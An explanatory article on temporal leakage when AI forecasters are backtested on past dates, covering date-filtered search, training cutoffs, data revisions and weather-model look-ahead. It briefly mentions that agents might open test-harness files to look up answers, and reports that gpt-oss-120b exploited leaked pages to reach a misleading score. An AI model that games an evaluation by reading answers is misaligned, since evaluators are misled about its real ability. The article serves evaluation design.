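# Temporal leakage when AI systems are tested on reconstructed past dates

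## What a backtest is and what it assumes

A backtest grades a forecaster on events that have already happened. The tester picks a past date, gives the forecaster only information that was available on that date, asks what will happen next, and compares the answers with what did happen. The practice comes from finance, where analysts test trading rules on historical prices. Researchers now apply it to AI forecasters, which are systems built on large language models (the software behind chatbots) that take a question about a coming event and return a probability. The main problem is temporal leakage, in which information from after the chosen date gets into the answer and the system earns credit for predicting something it had in effect already read.

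### Why testers go back in time

The straightforward way to test a forecaster is live evaluation, which means asking about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows and scoring the answers as the events resolve. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the gold standard, but impractical for anyone who needs results quickly. On ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with expert human forecasters, a new system waits 50 days for a place on the main leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A preliminary ranking, which counts only one of the two kinds of question, takes around 10 days. The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest that an AI won for the first time in September 2026, has a four-month horizon. A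 developer cannot wait four months to learn whether each reworded instruction helped. The questions also change from season to season, so spring and autumn scores are hard to compare.

A backtest returns its scores at once, and every system can face the same questions. Developers can also give their bots snapshots of past data and re-run them on the same events as often as they like, as the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes. Human forecasters can't be re-run in this way. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that a trader cannot say what she would have done in 2016 before the Brexit vote, because she cannot forget how it went. A simple trading rule, such as "Buy every company valued at less than ten times last year's earnings", contains no memory of any particular year, although whoever picked the rule may have had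 such memories, which is a separate problem. A tester can reset a language model and run it again, but the model carries a great deal of knowledge about the world, and some of that knowledge may come from after the date being simulated.

### Three dates and a set of tools

One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The system is supposed to answer as if it were 1 July 2026, a past date called the as-of date. The Office for National Statistics published the figure on 13 August, the resolution date. The model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contain nothing. A tester wants the training cutoff to come first, then the as-of date, then the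 resolution date.

The question about second-quarter growth was fair on 1 July, even though the quarter had ended, because nobody had published the estimate yet. Wang and colleagues therefore define what the system may use by when information was published, regardless of when the events it describes happened.

Some forecasters answer only from the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and that store what the model knows. Others add retrieval, which means they search for documents and read them before answering. An agent is a model that does this research in a loop, choosing what to search for, which page to open and when to stop. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 100 such tool calls per question. Retrieval improved the score of all eight models they tested, so a backtest that forbids it tests a weaker system than the one people would use. But an agent with access to the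 open web will find the answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) says the task then "collapses from forecasting into retrieval". Most of the difficulty of backtesting comes from having to give the agent a large body of documents while keeping out everything that appeared after the as-of date.

### The Brier score

The usual grade for a probability is the Brier score. If the forecaster gives probability $p$, and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score on that question is

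$$(p - y)^2$$

and the score on a whole test is the average over its questions. Lower is better. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that UK growth beats the threshold, and growth does beat it. The score is $(0.30 - 1)^2 = 0.49$. Had growth fallen short, the same forecast would have scored $(0.30 - 0)^2 = 0.09$. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, which makes 0.25 the natural mark for a forecaster who knows nothing and admits it.

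The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would "play the system", reporting whatever the grading scheme favoured instead of what they thought the weather would do. (His original version added up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2. The version now common for yes-or-no questions is half of that.) His remedy works for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Let $q$ be the probability the forecaster really believes and $p$ the one it reports. The score it should expect is

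$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The reported probability doesn't affect the second term, and the first term is zero only when $p = q$. A forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe. If they believe 30%, their expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%.

The same property makes the score very sensitive to leakage, since a system that has found the answer scores best by forecasting it confidently. If the 30% forecaster finds the August figures and moves to 95%, its score on that question drops from 0.49 to 0.0025. If this happens on ten questions out of a hundred, the average improves by about 0.05. This is a severe case, because the original forecast leaned the wrong way on all ten questions. Still, the best agent that Wang and colleagues tested removed only about 31% of the squared error of a constant 50% forecast,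 which lowers the score from 0.25 to about 0.17. The improvement from ten leaked questions would be more than half as large as that difference of about 0.08.

### The argument behind the score

What a tester wants from a backtest is a counterfactual: the probability the system would have given on the as-of date, had anyone asked it then. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, put it this way and add that no other forecast was ever of use, since a trader or analyst could have acted only on that one. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly. The step from "it scored well today" to "it would have forecast well then" depends on an argument, which most reports of backtest scores leave unstated:

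1. The documents the system read were public by the as-of date, in the wording in which the system read them.
2. Later events influenced neither the order of the search results nor the choice of questions.
3. The model's weights hold nothing from after the as-of date.
4. Nothing else in the test environment reveals later facts.
5. Therefore the score shows foresight.

Each of the four premises can fail while the other three hold, so a tester's work to secure one does not protect against failures in the others.

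The second premise can fail even if every page is genuinely old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. Wuhan is a very large city, so it would be odd for a 2018 search to give a virology laboratory such prominence. Today's search engine has probably absorbed what people came to care about in 2020, though nobody can re-run the 2018 engine to check. An agent reading those results would learn nothing false or recent from the pages themselves, but their selection would hint at later events. The choice of questions can also give things away. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can grade the answer only if the matter is already settled, and by 2035 only a "yes" could have settled it.

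The third premise can fail even when the archive contains nothing from after the as-of date. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a model trained on reports of the 2022 football World Cup will name Argentina as champion with near-certainty, even if it can retrieve only pages from before the tournament. This year's models are trained on events that were still in the future for last year's, so the same test on the same archive can be sound for one model and worthless for its successor. Wang and colleagues respond by setting the as-of date after the stated cutoffs of all the models they compare, and by building their question generator so that they can run it again for a later date. They also tested the models without retrieval. The best scored about 0.20, not far below the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast, and Wang and colleagues conclude that none of the models appears to know the outcomes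 from training. This is decent evidence that no model remembered most of the outcomes, but the test would not detect a model that remembered a few.

The fourth premise can fail because of a single line in the instructions. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer places before every conversation. The one for Anthropic's Claude app, in a version that Paleka and colleagues cite, reportedly stated that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025, although the model's own cutoff was November 2024. Anyone backtesting that app at December 2024 would have given it a fact from the following month. Agents add to the risk because they can use ordinary computer tools to explore the system they run on. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), which replayed three months of news to a set of agents, cut off general internet access and also hid the program running the test,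 its dataset and the folders of other runs. An agent that could open those files might have been able to look up the answers instead of forecasting them.

A failed premise does not necessarily mean that the score is too good, since a leaked page may be misleading or the system may overlook it. In practice, leaks tend to improve scores substantially. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026), one model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.11 with pages that strongly hinted at the outcome and 0.24 with clean pages. Even when a leak barely changes the score, the tester can't infer forecasting ability from it, because they no longer know how much of the score to credit to forecasting. Live evaluation avoids this problem because no page, ranking, weight or file can contain an outcome that does not yet exist. All four premises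 hold, but the tester has to wait for the outcome.

### How this differs from ordinary test contamination

People who evaluate language models already worry about test-set contamination, in which a test's questions and answers appear in the model's training data. The model can then recite the answers instead of reasoning. The standard countermeasures are to search the training text for copies of the test items, keep the items secret, or write new ones.

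Temporal leakage can occur even if the question never appeared in training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the fourth quarter of 2023. Suppose the as-of date is January 2023 and the model's training cutoff is mid-2024. A tester could write the question today in new wording, and the model would still have trained on eighteen months of reporting about factory closures, interest rates and emergency budgets. Some of those articles state the outcome. Many others only point towards one, but that is enough to move a forecast from 30% to 60%. Later events determined both the answer and what was written, so the text contains information about the answer. Zhang and Stadie illustrate this with a diagram of "bridge" data, their term for text written between the as-of date and the cutoff.

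Ordinary contamination means that a particular test item was in the training data. Temporal leakage is about dates, so the same article can be a leak or legitimate background depending on the as-of date the tester sets. Temporal leakage is also broader, because search results and test files can expose a model to later facts even if its training data contained none.

Terminology varies somewhat. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) describe leakage through training as a temporal form of test-set contamination. Their case is a model that reads a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee after training on text that reported the 2022 rise in inflation. They also found that a common tool for detecting ordinary contamination works poorly for the temporal form. Its scores are meant to detect whether a model has seen a given document,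 but they mostly sorted the documents by era and type.

### A page with the right date

While developing their replay, Goel and colleagues let an agent use the search service Brave with a date filter. One of the questions was which country the silver medallist in the women's downhill would represent at the Milan-Cortina Winter Olympics in February 2026. The simulated date was 30 January. The agent searched for favourites in the event and limited the results to 1 to 30 January. Brave returned a page from a fan-written Olympics encyclopedia. The page was dated 9 January 2026, a month before the race.

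The excerpt in the search results gave the date of the race, 8 February, and the medalists, Breezy Johnson of the United States (gold), Emma Aicher of Germany (silver) and Sofia Goggia of Italy (bronze). The agent did not have to open the page to see them. Most likely somebody created the entry in early January and somebody else added the medals later, but the entry's date did not change.

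## What a system could have known at a past date

The Olympics entry that Brave returned is an easy case, since any sensible rule would bar an agent from reading it. Other cases are harder, partly because "what the system could have known" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

### Three readings

In the broadest sense, a system could have known the whole public record, meaning everything published by the as-of date, however obscure the source. Wang and colleagues build their test on this definition. It is practical because a tester can check each document separately and only has to find out when its text became public.

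In a narrower sense, a system could have known only what was on the pages that someone researching the question on that date would have found with the search engines available then.

A tester can also ask about the model instead of the documents, namely what the same model would have known if its training had ended on the as-of date. The tester imagines that the developer ran the same training procedure on only the text that existed by then, and wants the answer the resulting model would give.

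Suppose a village newsletter reports in June that a local factory will close in the autumn, and the as-of date is 1 July. The newsletter is part of the public record, but a person searching that week for news of the factory's parent company would probably never have seen it. A model trained before that date might have had the newsletter in its training data and retained nothing from it. The public-record definition allows an agent to find the newsletter in a backtest, although later events may have raised its search ranking, as with the "wuhan" search. An agent that makes a hundred searches per question will also find things that a busy person would have missed. That's fine if the tester wants to know what such an agent could have done, but it complicates a comparison with people who forecast at the time.

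A model trained only on text up to the past date can also interpret the same page differently from the model being tested. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call the article's tone "optimistic", while a model that was also trained on text about the 2008 crisis might call it "negative". The second model's hindsight is in its weights, so it can affect the answer even when the article is authentic and the tester has handled the data correctly.

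If the as-of date falls after the training cutoff, the real model can stand in for one trained only on data available by the as-of date. It has learned nothing from after that date and, if anything, knows slightly less than it could have. If the as-of date falls before the cutoff, the tester needs a version of the model with an earlier cutoff, which doesn't exist for a commercial chatbot. Training one would not help much. Zhang and Stadie point out that a single clean model would need a cutoff before every question in the test, so by the later questions it would be too outdated to represent the model being tested.

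### When something happens and when anyone can read about it

A fact has an event date, a publication date, often one or more revision dates, and a date when an archive captured the copy that the agent reads. Backtests go wrong when a tester uses one of these dates in place of another.

The question about UK growth shows why the date of the event is the wrong date to filter on. The quarter was over by 1 July, but nobody could look up the growth figure yet. Estimating such figures is a standard task in economics, called nowcasting. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes it as estimating headline indicators in real time before their official release.

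A nowcaster on 1 July had some material. Caithness Business' *UK GDP* (2026), a report of 12 June, gave a fall of 0.1% for April, the first month of the quarter. The same report gave growth of 0.7% for the three months to April, a more cheerful number that mostly describes the winter. On 30 June the Office for National Statistics (ONS) confirmed growth of 0.6% for the first quarter, according to AJ Bell's *UK economy grows 0.6% in first quarter as expected*. The rest came later:

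| Date in 2026 | What the ONS published | Usable on 1 July? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | April: −0.1% on the month | Yes |
| 30 June | First quarter: 0.6%, unrevised | Yes |
| 13 August | Second quarter, first estimate: 0.4% | No |
| 30 September | Second quarter, revised: 0.5% | No |

*UK economy expands 0.4% in Q2 as services offset stagnant production* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reported that the first estimate of 0.4% matched what markets expected by then. It fell short of the 0.6% threshold, so the question resolved "no". Seven weeks later, *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (ONS, 2026) raised the figure to 0.5%, which doesn't change the answer because the question asks about the first estimate. If the question had asked whether second-quarter growth would exceed 0.4%, without specifying which estimate, the correct answer would have been "no" in August and "yes" in October. Lopez-Lira and colleagues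 avoid this problem by asking models for the earliest estimate of past growth and checking the answers against a Philadelphia Federal Reserve database that preserves figures as first published.

Data revisions contaminate what a system reads as well as how a tester grades it. The standard example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Paleka and colleagues, citing earlier work on financial backtests, report that Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002 and that many data repositories no longer hold the original values. If a stock-picking agent is tested as of the end of 1999 with the restated accounts in its database, it sees a warning that no investor had at the time. The test should use the figures Enron first published, even though they were wrong. Checking the database for errors would make the problem worse, because the original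 figures would fail the check and the restated ones would pass.

### What a capture date proves

The date an archive captured a page is better evidence of when its text was public than the publication date shown on the page. If the archive saved a copy on 20 June, the text was public by that date.

The release date printed on a page can be earlier or later than the date its text became available, as two ONS pages show. The ONS's *GDP first quarterly estimate, UK* (2026) for January to March has a release date of 14 May, but it also includes a correction dated 22 May at 15:25. The correction concerns a processing error in a series on company profits and did not affect total GDP. Still, an agent placed at 18 May that reads today's copy is reading text added four days later, even though the release date is before 18 May. The ONS page announcing the second-quarter release shows a release date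 of 13 August at 7:00am, yet a copy from before that hour was already online, with a notice that the release was "not yet published". A filter that used the printed date would exclude that earlier copy, although people could already read it and it contains no growth figure.

A capture date shows only that a text was public by then, and the text may have been published much earlier. If a newspaper prints a story on 28 June and the archive's crawler reaches it on 3 July, a strict rule excludes the story from a test dated 1 July, though any reader could have seen it. The agent then forecasts with less information than the public had, so a strict archive doesn't reproduce the information of the day either. Most testers would accept this because it lowers the agent's score instead of raising it.

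### Correct predictions and market prices

A page can contain the right answer without being a leak if it was published before the reconstructed date. If an economist correctly predicted on 20 June that second-quarter growth would be 0.4%, a forecaster on 1 July could have read that prediction and weighed it against others that differed.

Only the publication date separates a correct prediction from a leaked result, and a filter with access to the outcome can easily confuse the two. Wang and colleagues describe an award-nomination forecast that the filter in the Agentic Time Machine withheld because it matched the outcome, although it was published two days before the announcement. Their own reviewer is never given the question or the answer, and lets such forecasts through. This seems clearly the better rule, because a filter that removes correct predictions leaves the incorrect ones in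 place. The agent then reads a selection of opinion biased against the truth, and the gap may itself be a clue to the answer.

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the crowd's probability of that event. The price on the day before the as-of date was public and easy to find, so showing it to an agent does not leak information from the future, even if some traders acted on private knowledge.

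Wang and colleagues block known prediction-market sites to hide the market price, even though it was available on the as-of date. They use that price as the human forecast to beat, and an agent that could read it could simply copy it. Paleka and colleagues note more generally that comparing a model with a crowd becomes circular when the model has access to the crowd's numbers. The rule against market prices therefore protects the comparison rather than preventing temporal leakage. It also withholds information that a user who wanted the best available forecast on 1 July would have given the agent. A price from even a day after the as-of date could cause leakage, since it may already reflect later news.

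### The model that nobody trained

The earlier-trained model is the hardest of the three to use. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that once the real model has trained on the outcomes, questioning it cannot reveal what the earlier-trained model would have output.

Write $\theta$ for the weights of the real model, trained on everything, and $\theta_t$ for the weights that the same procedure would have produced from text up to the date $t$. Let $\delta_\theta(Q, P)$ be the answer that weights $\theta$ give to question $Q$ under an extra instruction $P$, such as "use only data before 2010". The tester wants

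$$Y_t^\star = \delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t, \varnothing),$$

the earlier-trained model's answer with no extra instruction. What the tester gets is $\delta_\theta(Q_t, P)$. The instruction changes the answer but leaves the weights as they were.

Suppose the model, under instruction, answers "yes". Lopez-Lira and colleagues construct two possible worlds in which the real model has the same weights, receives the same instruction and gives the same "yes". In one world the earlier-trained model would also have answered "yes", and in the other it would have answered "no". The worlds differ only in that counterfactual answer, which the tester can't observe, so no evidence from the real model can show which world is the actual one. The construction works for any observed answer and any counterfactual one, so the observed answer doesn't rule out any answer the earlier-trained model might have given.

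If a model's training data includes text written after the test date, a correct forecast could come from either skill or recall. Incorrect forecasts don't show that the model isn't using later information, because a model trained on a great deal of text about 2007 also has material on what people in 2007 expected, and it can imitate their mistaken forecasts. Asking many differently worded questions doesn't resolve the ambiguity, and neither does asking for probabilities instead of a single answer. Fine-tuning the model to forget doesn't help either, because testers can't tell from its answers whether it has lost the information or learned to withhold it.

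The proof is sound, but its sweeping conclusion depends on how little it assumes. It requires only that some setting of the weights could produce each answer, and it places no restriction on how the earlier-trained model relates to the real one. With no link between the two, one naturally carries no information about the other. Most people would accept some link. If a model gives a 60% chance to an obscure event that it shows no sign of remembering, it would be odd to insist that the earlier-trained model might just as easily have given it 1%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues reply that the obvious assumption, that the instruction works, can't be verified without looking inside the model, and that failing to find a memory doesn't prove there isn't one. Any claim about the earlier-trained model therefore needs an assumption from somewhere other than the scores, and the tester ought to state it.

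Temporal leakage isn't a problem for tasks whose answer doesn't depend on later events, such as pulling a reported number out of a document. To identify these tasks, Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would differ if the analyst knew what happened next. It would differ for some tasks that look safe, such as "Extract all risks mentioned in this 2007 earnings call," because a reader who knows which risks came true will pick out different sentences. It would always differ for forecasting, so the backtests discussed here need another method. A tester can disguise the text, provided that later knowledge no longer affects the answer and enough remains for the model to show some skill, or use a model whose training stopped before the date being tested.

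The remaining option is to ask about events after the training cutoff, and to ask about enough of them. Researchers often report a large test on older questions and add a small one on newer questions as a reassurance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why that isn't reassuring. When the newer set is much the smaller, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

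where $p$ is the accuracy on the $n$ newer questions. Say a model is right 60% of the time on questions it can't have seen, and memory lifts this to 70% on the older ones. With 50 newer questions the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and a one-sided test at the usual 5% level would miss the ten-point gap more often than it found it. If the newer questions are numerous enough to be informative, they should be the main test.

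Other researchers have more limited aims. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test for signs of hindsight in the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer, but doesn't try to remove the hindsight. Zhang and Stadie prove an impossibility result of their own for scores, then show that an outside reference, such as a sister model with a different cutoff, can recover the average inflation over many questions if certain assumptions hold. This corrects the score for the test as a whole but doesn't recover the earlier-trained model's answer to any particular question.

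### A record better than anything known at the time

In weather forecasting, researchers can and do train models only on data from before the test period. *GraphCast* (2022) trained four versions of an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, on data running from 1979 to the end of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020, and tested each version only on later years. The researchers did not look at the test years until they had fixed the design. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips, which is practical to repeat. This method keeps later data out of the model's weights, but later information can still get in through the starting conditions.

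A weather model starts from a description of the whole atmosphere at one moment and steps forward in time. Instruments don't cover the whole atmosphere, so forecasters build the description by combining an earlier forecast with observations from a window of several hours. For past weather, most AI models use ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that uses decades of past observations to produce a best estimate for every hour. ERA5 uses two 12-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 and from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC, so its description of midnight draws on observations made up to nine hours later. A model that starts from that description and predicts the weather at 06:00 has indirectly used measurements made up to three hours after the time it is predicting.

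ECMWF's live forecasts, known as HRES, also use observations made after their labelled time, but only up to three hours after. This is legitimate because those observations are in before the forecast is issued. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) note in *WeatherBench 2*, a public benchmark for weather forecasting models, that the forecast labelled midnight comes out between 5.75 and 7 hours later. The label is a convention, and the forecast's true as-of time is the hour of issue. The same reasoning does not justify ERA5's use of later observations, since nobody could have had its data in real time.

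The GraphCast team dealt with the mismatch by starting every GraphCast forecast at 06:00 or 18:00 UTC, when ERA5, like HRES, uses observations from only up to three hours later. They also scored forecasts only against conditions at those hours, so that the reference data had equal look-ahead. However, HRES forecasts from 06:00 and 18:00 stop at 3.75 days, so for longer ranges the team had to compare GraphCast with HRES runs from midnight and noon, a difference they expected to favour HRES slightly.

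WeatherBench 2 starts its forecasts at midnight and noon, so the starting data can include observations from up to nine hours later, rather than three. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that important comparison forecasts existed only for those hours and that most earlier evaluations of AI models had used them. They estimate that this extra look-ahead lowers GraphCast's root-mean-square error, a measure of typical forecast error, by up to 5%. To account for this, they include a physical model that also starts from ERA5 and so has the same advantage. They also include versions of GraphCast and another AI model, Pangu-Weather, that start from the data ECMWF had at the time. These versions score about the same as the ones that start from ERA5.

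The leak is real but modest. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) counts the longer window as a six-hour advantage, while *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) treats the effect of unequal look-ahead as small, particularly for forecasts many days out. The effect matters most when two models perform almost equally well. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) recommends the simplest fix: compare only models that start from the same description of the atmosphere, and score them against that description.

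ERA5's use of observations from the following morning suits a climate historian, who wants the best possible account of midnight. A backtest needs the account that forecasters had when they made their forecasts, including its gaps and mistakes. Any later information makes the test less faithful to that account, so a tester can't make a backtest safe by using better data. For example, the estimate of UK growth in 2025 stood at 1.4% until 30 June 2026, when the ONS cut it to 1.3%. On 30 September, the ONS cut it again, to 1.2%. An agent placed at 1 July 2026 should use 1.3%, because the 1.2% figure, though closer to the truth, wasn't available until September.

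## Search results that contain later facts

The Olympics entry that revealed the downhill medalists reached the agent despite a date filter. Testers have relied on such filters because they are free and easy to use. The tester adds a date to the query, and the search engine leaves out pages it classifies as newer. But the engine is still searching today's web, and hiding parts of it doesn't restore the web as it was on the earlier date.

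### What a date filter does

Google's help pages describe the "before:" operator as a way to find documents last updated before a given date. Even if it did this perfectly, it would miss pages that were edited or taken down after that date. For example, a search dated 1 July would omit an article published in May and edited in August, although anyone could have read the May version on 1 July.

The date filter also lets newer text through, because the search engine often has no reliable date for it. Google tells site owners that the date it shows for a page is a best estimate based on several factors, any of which can be wrong. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* quotes Danny Sullivan, Google's search liaison, as saying that site owners have no standard way to mark when they published or republished something, and that some give no date at all. He also described the date operators as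 still in beta, six years after their launch.

If a search engine's estimate of a page's date is too early, the engine returns the current version of the page. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

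### An audit of 393 questions

In a study published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, El Lahib and colleagues measured how often search engines' date filters fail. They took 393 questions from tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus that had resolved between 2021 and 2025, and used the day each question opened as its as-of date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question. The team ran searches on Google with the "before:" operator and on DuckDuckGo with its date-range filter, and fetched roughly 100 different pages per question from each. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

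The team had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, grade every page. The model received the question, its answer, the as-of date and the page's text, or selected passages if the page was long. It scored each page from 0 to 4 on how much information from after the as-of date helped to answer the question. Its instructions illustrate the scale with an invented question, asked as of January 2021, about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024. A copyright line reading 2024 scores 0 because it is later but irrelevant. News that the treaty's secretariat renamed a working group in 2024 scores 1. A report that X joined a related initiative in 2023 scores 2, and a report that X's parliament took up a ratification bill that year scores 3. A page that settles the answer scores 4, such as an official registry showing that X has ratified the treaty and Y is ineligible.

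About a third of the pages contained some information from after the as-of date: 33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo. The shares of questions with at least one page at or above a given score were much higher:

| Highest score among a question's pages | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more (on topic, but no help) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more (weak hint) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more (major leakage) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
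| 4 (answer revealed) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The page rate and the question rates count different things. A page counts towards the third even if its only later content is a copyright line. A question counts as compromised if a single page out of about a hundred is bad. If a share $r$ of pages reveals the answer, and those pages are scattered at random, the chance of finding at least one among $n$ pages is

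$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

Google returned 99 pages per question on average, so if revealing pages were scattered at random, a share of just over 0.5% would produce the 41%. But revealing pages cluster, because an event that one site reports is usually on others too, so the true share is probably closer to 1%. The risk to a backtest therefore depends on how many pages the system reads. A forecaster that opens five pages per question will seldom find a revealing one by chance, while an agent that opens a hundred often will.

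The same arithmetic magnifies the judge's mistakes. Two people checked the judge by labelling 134 pages, with at least 19 at each score. It matched their scores on 76.1% of pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. For pages that reveal the answer, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.82. These results are respectable but probably slightly inflated, because the team used the same labelled pages to refine the judge's instructions. A sample of 134 is also too small to detect rare errors. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, about 39% of questions would have at least one falsely flagged page. The question-level figures are therefore less certain than they appear, although the forecasting results below indicate that many of the flags were right.

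Older as-of dates had more leakage:

| Year the question opened | Google pages with later information | DuckDuckGo pages with later information |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

Overall, a third of the pages contained information from after the as-of date, but more than half of the pages belong to questions from 2025, which lowers this rate. For a backtest set in 2021 or 2022, the rate would be nearly a half. El Lahib and colleagues suggest this is because older pages have had longer to accumulate updates. A more recent as-of date helps, but even for 2025 more than a quarter of the pages contained later information. The set had no questions that opened in 2024.

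### How later facts get onto old pages

One question, opened on 11 November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. Google's filter returned a database of North Korean launches from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The database first appeared in 2017, and its editors kept adding launches through 2023. A careful forecaster would look for this kind of source, which is useful because people keep it up to date.

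For the same question, the filter returned a 2016 article whose own text contained nothing from after the as-of date. But the page's related-articles box included a snippet about a December 2023 launch, which answers the question. Websites commonly update these boxes automatically, so a page can reveal later facts even if nobody has edited the article since publication.

A second line of defence, rejecting pages whose listed update date is too late, fails when that date is wrong. Another question, from 18 November 2021, asked whether a new member would join NATO before 2024. The results included the Council on Foreign Relations' candidate tracker for the 2020 American election. The page was supposedly last updated in 2020, but it contained a reference to Finland joining NATO in 2023.

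In the fourth route, a page suggests the outcome by omitting an event it would have listed. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. It listed no war, so a reader could reasonably conclude that none had happened. The judge could give such a page at most a 3, since an omission is weaker evidence than a statement. This page would pass a filter that checks for the outcome but not one that checks for any later date.

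*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system of that name, adds cases from search services built for software. In one, a request for information on shares in the fashion company Tapestry had an as-of date of 21 July 2024. The service returned the price on 23 July 2025, taken from a live widget on a finance site, and used it to estimate the price a year earlier. A request about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, with the same as-of date, returned his rating from December 2024 because the service had used the current Wikipedia article.

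Date-filtered search can increase a model's leakage. In a stock-ranking test in *TEMPO* (2026), Qwen3-30B's leakage rate was 5.4% with only an instruction to respect the date, and 9.8% with search results that had passed a hard date filter. The filter had missed financial news about later price movements.

### What leaking pages do to a forecast

To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues selected 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff, for which Google had returned at least one page with a score of 4. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast the questions with different sets of pages:

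| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages only | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

Strongly leaking pages cut the mean by more than half. The medians better reflect a typical question. A median of 0.090 corresponds to a forecast 30 percentage points from the truth, and 0.014 to one about 12 points away. The means are much higher because the model was badly wrong on some questions, even when it had a page that supposedly revealed the answer. Either the model misread those pages or the judge misgraded them. The model did better with both revealing pages and pages scored 3 than with revealing pages alone. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the pages scored 3 help it corroborate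 the revealing ones. That's plausible, but a difference of 0.02 on 93 questions could also be chance.

The experiment shows how much leaks can help when they are present, not how much they help an average backtest. It used only questions for which a page revealed the answer. In the leaking conditions, the model read only those pages, whereas in an ordinary backtest it would have to notice them among dozens of others. The same model did the grading and the forecasting, so it may have misread a page in the same way both times. Because it knew the answers when grading, it may also have mistaken some correct early predictions for leaks.

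The choice of model may also have enlarged the effect. When the developers of the AIA system tested gpt-oss-120b on questions from busy prediction markets, it scored 0.108 (lower is better), ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.120 and OpenAI's o3 at 0.124. They then found that 17% of its news queries had returned later information, affecting 57% of the questions. They called the result a mirage and concluded that the model exploited leaks more effectively than any other they had tested.

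*AIA Forecaster* also contains the best evidence that leakage can be almost harmless. The developers estimate that about 1.65% of search results for ForecastBench questions leaked. Removing everything their AI judge had flagged changed the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags gave 0.1166. However, a hand check of 502 search records found 25 leaks, 9 of which the judge had missed, so a check that relies on this judge leaves many leaks in place. If unflagged results in general contained leaks as often as those in the hand-checked sample (9 in 421), the share of leaked results would be nearer 3%. This is still far below the third that El Lahib and colleagues report, mainly because the AIA judge looked for signs that the system had learned of later events and ignored harmless later details. The more comparable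 figure from El Lahib and colleagues' audit is the share of pages that reveal an answer, which is about 1%.

The clean pages made practically no difference, 0.242 against 0.244. Taken at face value, this means that the whole apparent benefit of search on these questions came from leaks. That would cast doubt on any report that search improves forecasts if it was based on a date-filtered backtest.

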